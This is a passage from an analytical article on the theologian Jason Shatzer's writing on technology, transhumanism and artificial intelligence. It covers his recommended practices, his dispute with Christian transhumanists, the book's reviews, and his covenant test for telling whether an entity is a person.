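The chapter on experience is largely about smartphones. Shatzer told Schuurman that many people now plan how to display an event while they are living through it. He contrasts this with the incarnation and the figure of the storyteller. According to the review on Bob on Books, he recommends gardening, homemaking and hospitality to people who neglect the place where they live in favour of somewhere online.

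In the chapter on relationships, Shatzer returns to the robot seals that some nursing homes give to residents. In the historical theologian Joey Cochran's summary, the old person may come to see the machine as the more reliable companion, while relatives who no longer provide care lose some of their own emotional ability. To counter this, Shatzer proposes the practice of the Lord's Supper, the shared bread and wine of Christian worship, and takes the real friend as his model. In the last of the four chapters, he contrasts people who create and manage a self online with the children in Jesus's teaching, who enter the kingdom of God in humility.

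Shatzer ends the book by recommending that people gather at a table to eat food that somebody took trouble to prepare. He concedes that the cook will need knives, pans and electricity, so he is not telling people to avoid technology. A meal is slow enough for conversation, and someone has to make a sacrifice to serve the others. If Smith is right that routines train desire, sharing meals should train people to accept limits and obligations.

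The reviewer at Bob on Books asked of such practices, "Are these enough?" They look small beside the industry Shatzer describes. Sloane similarly complains that Shatzer offers criticism and disciplined abstinence but says too little about putting technology to good use. He points out that Christians have used online games for discipleship, and that the pandemic showed what churches could do with live-streaming. In the interview with Schuurman, Shatzer did advise engineers to question whether efficiency is always good. He said software lets him quickly give a student next semester's schedule, which can tempt him to spend less time getting to know the student.

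The modesty of Shatzer's counterpractices is a strength in one respect, because a family that eats together loses nothing if he is wrong about transhumanism.

### The debate with Christian transhumanists

Some Christians think Shatzer has misjudged the movement. The Christian Transhumanist Association defines a Christian transhumanist as someone who advocates using science and technology to transform the human condition in a way consistent with following Christ. Shatzer (2021) quotes the association's statement of belief in full in *Fake and Future "Humans"*. Members affirm that God's mission includes renewing creation, and that Christ calls them to work against "illness, hunger, oppression, injustice, and death". They regard science and technology as a natural outgrowth of being made in God's image. Like Shatzer, they take love of God and neighbour as their guide.

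Shatzer also argues that people of faith should take part in the conversations that will shape the future, including those about AI and genetic engineering, because Christians who stay away leave the decisions to others. The theologian Ted Peters quotes this practical argument in a 2024 article.

Shatzer told Schuurman that in one way transhumanism and Christianity are "very compatible", because Christians work to relieve suffering in the name of a king whose kingdom will have none. By contrast, Russell Moore, then president of the ERLC, compared Christian transhumanists to a "carnivorous vegan society", as Ashcraft reports in *'Christian transhumanist' engages scientists about the future*.

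Shatzer disagrees with them about where people should place their hope. He thinks transhumanism tends towards a worldview that trusts human ingenuity and has no room for a personal God, and he doubts that Christians can pick out the good parts. According to a review for The Gospel Coalition, he also says in the book that many Christian transhumanists draw, at least implicitly, on open and process theology, in which God changes and adapts along with creation. In 2021 he added an argument from the ethicist Jeffrey Bishop, who thinks that calling human beings "co-creators" with God merely makes a utilitarian calculation sound religious.

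Shatzer and the association also disagree about the history of transhumanism. Shatzer told Schuurman that it "began as a purely secular movement", while the association traces it to Dante in 1320 and then to the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, whose friend Huxley gave the word its modern use. The movement's origins don't settle much, since it could have Christian roots without being Christian today, and Christians could adopt some of its aims even if it began as secular.

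The association does not appear to have answered Shatzer directly, but related groups have replied to similar criticism. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Beyond Disappointing Dreams of Sectarian Eschatology* (2024) objects that another critic treats transhumanism as inherently secular and almost completely ignores its religious forms. Jonathan Gunnell, vice president of the Christian association, co-wrote ISCAST's paper, which includes an argument that Christianity and transhumanism need each other.

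The best reply to Shatzer is in the association's statement. Its members believe that technology, together with following Christ, will help people "become more human". If they mean it, posthumanism is not their goal, and Shatzer's definition doesn't fit them. He could still doubt that they can keep to that aim while working alongside people who want something else, but that doubt is a prediction about the alliance and doesn't show that their beliefs contradict each other.

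### Reception

Most reviewers recommended the book. John Bombaro, a Lutheran pastor writing in *Modern Reformation*, thought it deserved the "widest possible readership", especially among parents. Jeph Holloway of East Texas Baptist University called it well-informed, balanced and accessible. Coyle Neal, a political scientist at another Baptist university, highly recommended it in his Patheos review, *The robots aren't coming, they're already here*. He added, though, that transhumanists have "the kernel of a good idea", since Christians also hope for better bodies. In an endorsement for the publisher, the philosopher of technology Albert Borgmann praised the book's calm tone.

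Much of this praise came from people who shared Shatzer's theology. Kimmel predicted that such readers would like the book best, and he found its contrast between transhumanism and Christianity too sharp. The most thorough criticism came from Sloane, himself a Baptist minister and former doctor. He judged that Shatzer largely achieves his aim of teaching Christians to be discerning, but found the book piecemeal, with ideas that appear in one chapter and never return. He was most surprised that a book with "the Image of God" in its title has no sustained account of what a human being is.

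## Artificial intelligence and what makes a person

Shatzer had already partly answered Sloane's 2022 complaint in "Fake and Future 'Humans'", published in spring 2021 in an issue of the *Southwestern Journal of Theology* on the doctrine of humankind. The "fake humans" of the title are artificial intelligences, and the "future humans" are the enhanced people transhumanists hope for. Shatzer treats the two subjects as only partly overlapping, since much of AI has nothing to do with transhumanism and transhumanists want more than to merge with machines.

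Shatzer thinks both subjects bring out the same paradox. People treat "human" as something each individual may define when they talk about themselves, but they treat human traits as fixed when they talk about their machines, so that a thermostat can be "intelligent". He later criticizes techno-utopians in particular for this. He says they insist on an essential definition of intelligence but resist one of a human being, because their whole project is to exceed what people are now.

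This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because an engineer can define intelligence while regarding the human species as unfinished, just as a biologist can define flight and still think that birds might evolve into something that can't fly. Shatzer has a better version of the objection, which he takes from Ysabel Johnson, a contributor to a 2018 book on Christianity and transhumanism. Transhumanists describe humanity as formless, yet they assume that people fundamentally want control and progress, which is a claim about human nature. They could reply that people only happen to want these things now, but that doesn't help with mind uploading, because anyone who promises that a person will survive on a hard drive has to explain what makes the upload the same person.

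### The AI of 2021

Shatzer borrows his definitions of AI from the mathematician John Lennox, who describes a robot as a machine that typically does one task requiring intelligence when a person does it. One of Shatzer's household examples is a smart thermostat, which uses the room temperature, the time and the weather forecast to calculate how long to run the furnace. The thermostat is "narrow" AI, and so is a robot vacuum, which can only clean floors. "General" AI could learn to do anything, and Shatzer expects it would quickly surpass people in many areas.

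Early programmers wrote out every instruction. Shatzer did the same in second grade, when his class steered simple robots around a course at an Idaho college. Progress stalled during the AI winters because some tasks were too complicated to write out and computers were too weak. In machine learning, the system instead finds patterns in a set of examples and builds its own procedure from them. Shatzer cites three economists who consider "prediction" a better word for this than "intelligence". If Amazon could predict purchases well enough, it might make more money by shipping goods before customers ordered them and accepting returns of what they didn't want.

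An essayist for the Theopolis Institute, a Christian study centre, describes a contest in May 2026 in which a humanoid robot sorted 12,732 packages in ten hours, only 192 fewer than a human intern. Thermostats and vacuums are therefore a poor guide to what machines can now do. This makes Shatzer's remarks about jobs more pressing, but it does not affect his account of personhood, because he never based it on what machines cannot do.

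### Six challenges

Shatzer groups the effects of AI and transhumanism under six headings. Under the first, self-definition, he repeats his 2019 book's warning about the slow influence of transhumanism.

Shatzer warns that people may reduce themselves and their neighbours to data, or to their work. He thinks the data could do great good, but he objects to the idea that it can represent a whole person, because in his view human beings are more than physical bodies. He could have made this objection without so large a claim, since a hospital's records leave out most of a patient's life even if the patient is entirely physical.

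Under the third heading, commercial interests, Shatzer relies on the futurist Amy Webb, who argued that six American and three Chinese companies controlled the direction of AI. The American companies had to bring products to market quickly, while the Chinese ones served their government's long-term plans. In the best of Webb's three scenarios, companies and countries cooperate for the common good, and in the worst, China becomes dominant and finally eliminates the West. Shatzer concludes that Christians should ask how technology can serve love of neighbour across a whole society as well as in private life. His 2019 book dealt mainly with individuals, families and churches.

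His most serious worry comes under the fourth heading, surveillance and justice. Police use machine learning to decide which areas to patrol, and courts use it to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. The system learns from past cases, including their verdicts, so it will reproduce any injustice in them. Shatzer adds that nobody knows how such a system reaches its results. It might be relying on race, and if it is too complex for anyone to understand, "there is no way to evaluate the ethics" of its decisions.

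That conclusion is too strong, because officials can test a system without understanding it. They could give it two files that differ only in the defendant's race, which would expose the overt reliance on race that Shatzer mentions. A system might use a defendant's neighbourhood as a substitute for race, so they would also need to compare how often it wrongly marks people of each race as dangerous. But these tests only check results, so officials can't use them to tell a particular defendant why the sentence was longer, and a court owes the defendant a reason. A judge's mind is opaque too, but a judge has to state grounds that a higher court can reject. Shatzer is therefore right about the narrower point that nobody should go to prison on grounds that no one can state.

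Shatzer quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who asks whether a society should accept only algorithms it can look inside. Some systems are opaque only because their owners keep them secret, and a law could change that. But Fry points out that opening them might make them less effective, and crime might rise. She asks how much safety people would give up to protect the freedom of the innocent. Shatzer calls how to make machine learning ethical one of the most profound questions about AI and wonders whether regulation would halt development and profit, but he goes no further. This is odd in an article meant to show that a doctrine of humanity can guide such choices. He could have argued from the belief that every defendant bears God's image, which would seem to count heavily against jailing innocent people to lower the crime rate.

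Under his fifth heading, warfare, Shatzer draws on the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who thought AI had moved from an age of expertise to an age of data, in which China had the advantage. He also cites Paul Scharre, a former soldier who worked on policy for autonomous weapons. Scharre thinks AI could make war more precise but warns against a rush to weapons that choose their own targets, because a decision to kill requires understanding context. One such weapon, the Israeli Harpy drone, could already find enemy radar and destroy it without a person's approval. Shatzer asks what international policy could limit these weapons but doesn't propose one.

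The dangers Shatzer describes come from companies, governments and armies that use AI badly, or from what people come to believe about themselves. He expects general AI to surpass people, but does not discuss whether advanced AI might escape human control altogether.

Under the last heading, on the limits of machines, Shatzer warns against hype. He agrees with Scharre that machines cannot create meaning or tell people what to value. Even if a machine gave excellent advice, people would still be responsible for deciding whether to take it.

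### Work and leisure

Shatzer presents two forecasts about jobs. Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, linked unemployment to drug abuse, domestic violence and depression, and concluded that people need work more than work needs them. Other writers expected people and machines to collaborate, and doubted that any teacher or nurse would lose a job to AI. Shatzer doesn't choose between the forecasts, but says that in either case people should not base their identity on their work.

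Shatzer wrote about automation and work in "Robots, Jobs, and Leisure", a guest commentary in *Ethics & Medicine* 35:2 (Summer 2019). The abstract of his 2018 talk on the same theme, CBHD's "Robots, Leisure, and Being Human", begins with a warning from the bioethicist Nigel Cameron that automation may put full employment out of reach in many economies. Evangelicals had recently written a great deal about "faith and work", treating meaningful work as part of living in the image of God. Shatzer saw that this leaves Christians with little to tell people who have no work.

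Shatzer draws his answer from Josef Pieper, a Catholic philosopher who wrote on leisure after the Second World War. As Torres explains, Pieper objected to a culture that values effort whatever its purpose, and he saw celebration, not idleness, as the essence of leisure, with worship as the highest example. Shatzer wants an account of human beings that rests on worship as well as work, since robots may take people's jobs but can't worship in their place.

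This addresses the loss of meaning but not the loss of wages, which the abstract leaves to "wise political leaders". Yang's claim is also a problem for this view, because if unemployment often leads to addiction, free time alone does not give people leisure in Pieper's sense. Shatzer could reply that people need practice at leisure, as his theory of habits would suggest. The problem is less speculative than it was in 2018. In *The Leisure Ethic*, a review of a 2026 book on the end of work, Rich notes that driverless taxis now operate in a handful of American cities.

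An essayist in Christianity Today (2026) also uses Pieper but asks for more than Shatzer did. God did not tell the Israelites to rest while others did forced labour for them, so the essayist wants people to pause their robots too, for the people's own sake. This counterpractice is a clear rule, but a refrigerator also runs overnight without keeping its owner from resting, and it is harder to see why another machine would.

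The essayist for the Theopolis Institute gives a better reason not to base human worth on work. The package-sorting contest rested on the assumption that people and machines belong on one scale, and anyone who defends human worth by output has to defend it again whenever the machines improve. Defences based on reasoning or language have the same problem, and Shatzer tries to avoid them too.

### The covenant test

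Shatzer ends the 2021 article by asking how anyone can recognise a person. His "quick litmus test question" is whether the entity can make or break a covenant with God.

Shatzer concedes that if Christians understand the image of God as a set of abilities, machines may well copy many of them, and so may an intelligence built from a copied brain. But he holds that personhood is a gift from God to those God calls into relationship with himself, not a set of abilities. Copying the abilities therefore does not make a person, and human beings can only acknowledge the gift.

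Shatzer wants to exclude machines from personhood, but this argument doesn't do so. If personhood is God's to give, engineers can't confer it, but neither can parents. On Shatzer's view, parents produce a child and God makes the child a person. The argument allows that God could do the same for something an engineer produced. To exclude machines, Shatzer needs the further premise that God does not call them into relationship, which he doesn't defend.

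The wording causes more trouble, because a newborn cannot make or break a covenant. Churches that baptise infants can answer that the child already belongs to the covenant through its parents. Michael Horton, the theologian whom Shatzer quotes in support of the test, comes from that tradition. This answer is harder for Shatzer to give because he is a Baptist, and Baptists baptise only those who profess faith for themselves. An adult with severe dementia is an easier case if they made their promises earlier, since a covenant, like a marriage, can last after one party has forgotten it, but someone with a profound mental disability from birth has no earlier promise to rely on.

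There is no reason to think Shatzer would deny that any of these people are persons. He could say that God calls every human being, or that human beings are the kind of creature that makes covenants, whatever one individual can do. Horton's remark that human beings are "uniquely suited" to be God's covenant partners fits the second reply. But on either reply, a person is someone God has called or a member of the human species, and whether that individual "can make or break" a covenant is irrelevant. The word "can" makes personhood depend on ability. Shatzer can avoid this only if he stops using the question as a test, because an observer cannot see whom God has called.

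Shatzer counts angels as persons. To avoid having to work out an angelic covenant, he changes the wording and suggests that a person is one who can exist in obedience or disobedience to God. This includes angels, though it fits badly with Horton's "uniquely". But obedience is also an ability, so the new wording doesn't solve the problem of the newborn.

Shatzer recalls that the disciple Thomas called the risen Jesus "My Lord and My God". He says that a machine might repeat statements that sound like praise, but only a person can give that answer and live by it. He is right that reciting a creed is different from believing it, which seems to exclude a chatbot that only recites praise. But "live by" refers to conduct, and a machine that acts in the world might copy the conduct too. Shatzer would then have to rely on the claim that God has not made the machine a person.

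The uploaded mind is the hardest case. It might remember its baptism and consider itself bound by the promises made there. It is bound only if it is the same person, which the covenant test cannot determine. Two copies of the mind would both claim the same promises. Shatzer raises the problem of copies earlier in the article, as he had in the 2019 book, but he does not return to it when he rejects the upload's personhood, although it would have helped his argument.

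Readers who don't share Shatzer's faith can't use the test, and neither could a court deciding whether a machine has rights. But they can accept his criticism of using lists of abilities to define a person. A list strict enough to exclude every machine will probably exclude some human beings too, which is a good reason to look elsewhere for what makes a person matter.

Shatzer says that secular thinkers cannot give a solid definition of a person, partly because they refuse to let God speak, but he does not show this. He notes that the philosopher Susan Schneider discusses four theories of the person and roughly combines two of them, but he says that her argument would take him too far from his topic.

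### Schneider and machine consciousness

In *Artificial You* (2019), as Shatzer reports it, Schneider also argues that if people have any reason to believe an AI is conscious, they should give it the same rights as other sentient beings. She thinks they should take great care not to create consciousness, and should limit the development of AI for that reason. Shatzer neither accepts nor rejects this, but he then speaks of "something mirroring human rights", which goes beyond the principle he reports, because animals are sentient beings too.

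Schneider asks whether a machine can feel, and Shatzer asks whether it can stand in a relationship with God. Both could be right about the same machine, since it might feel without being capable of that relationship. A dog is conscious and presumably fails the covenant test, but torturing it is still wrong. Similarly, if a machine could suffer, showing that it was not a person would not justify treating it however people liked. Shatzer wants Christian doctrine to guide how people "treat" new technologies, but the covenant test offers no guidance on this point. Schneider's principle does, but its standard of "any reason" is very easy to meet, because a chatbot that learned from human writing will produce talk about feelings whether or not it has any.

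Shatzer's own theology gives him a reason for caution, because if people can only acknowledge personhood, not grant it, they can also fail to acknowledge it. He could answer that nothing in scripture suggests that God calls machines. That is a serious consideration for a Christian, although the biblical writers did not have such machines in mind.

### Statements since 2022

Shatzer has published little about AI since the 2021 article, at least under his own name and in places the public can easily find. He reused the covenant test in an undated post for BibleMesh, which was probably written before January 2023 because it gives his title as associate dean, which he no longer used by then. Pilgrim Radio interviewed him about transhumanism and Christian discipleship in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. He may also have discussed AI at the 2024 conference on personhood.

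The newest article on AI in Shatzer's Union University profile is from 2021. A list of his recorded talks at the university runs to March 2025, and none has AI in its title. In the latest, a podcast, he explained what a provost does and described his hopes for the university's academic work.

Other writers have applied Shatzer's earlier ideas to AI. In an article on the subject, Thacker (2024) quotes him on how a smartphone with a camera changes what its owner sees, alongside media theorist Neil Postman's remark that everything looks like data to a person with a computer. Shatzer's quotation is about phones, so it is not evidence of what he thinks about chatbots.

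If Union has an AI policy, it is not readily available, and neither is any statement by Shatzer, as provost, on whether students may use chatbots in their work.
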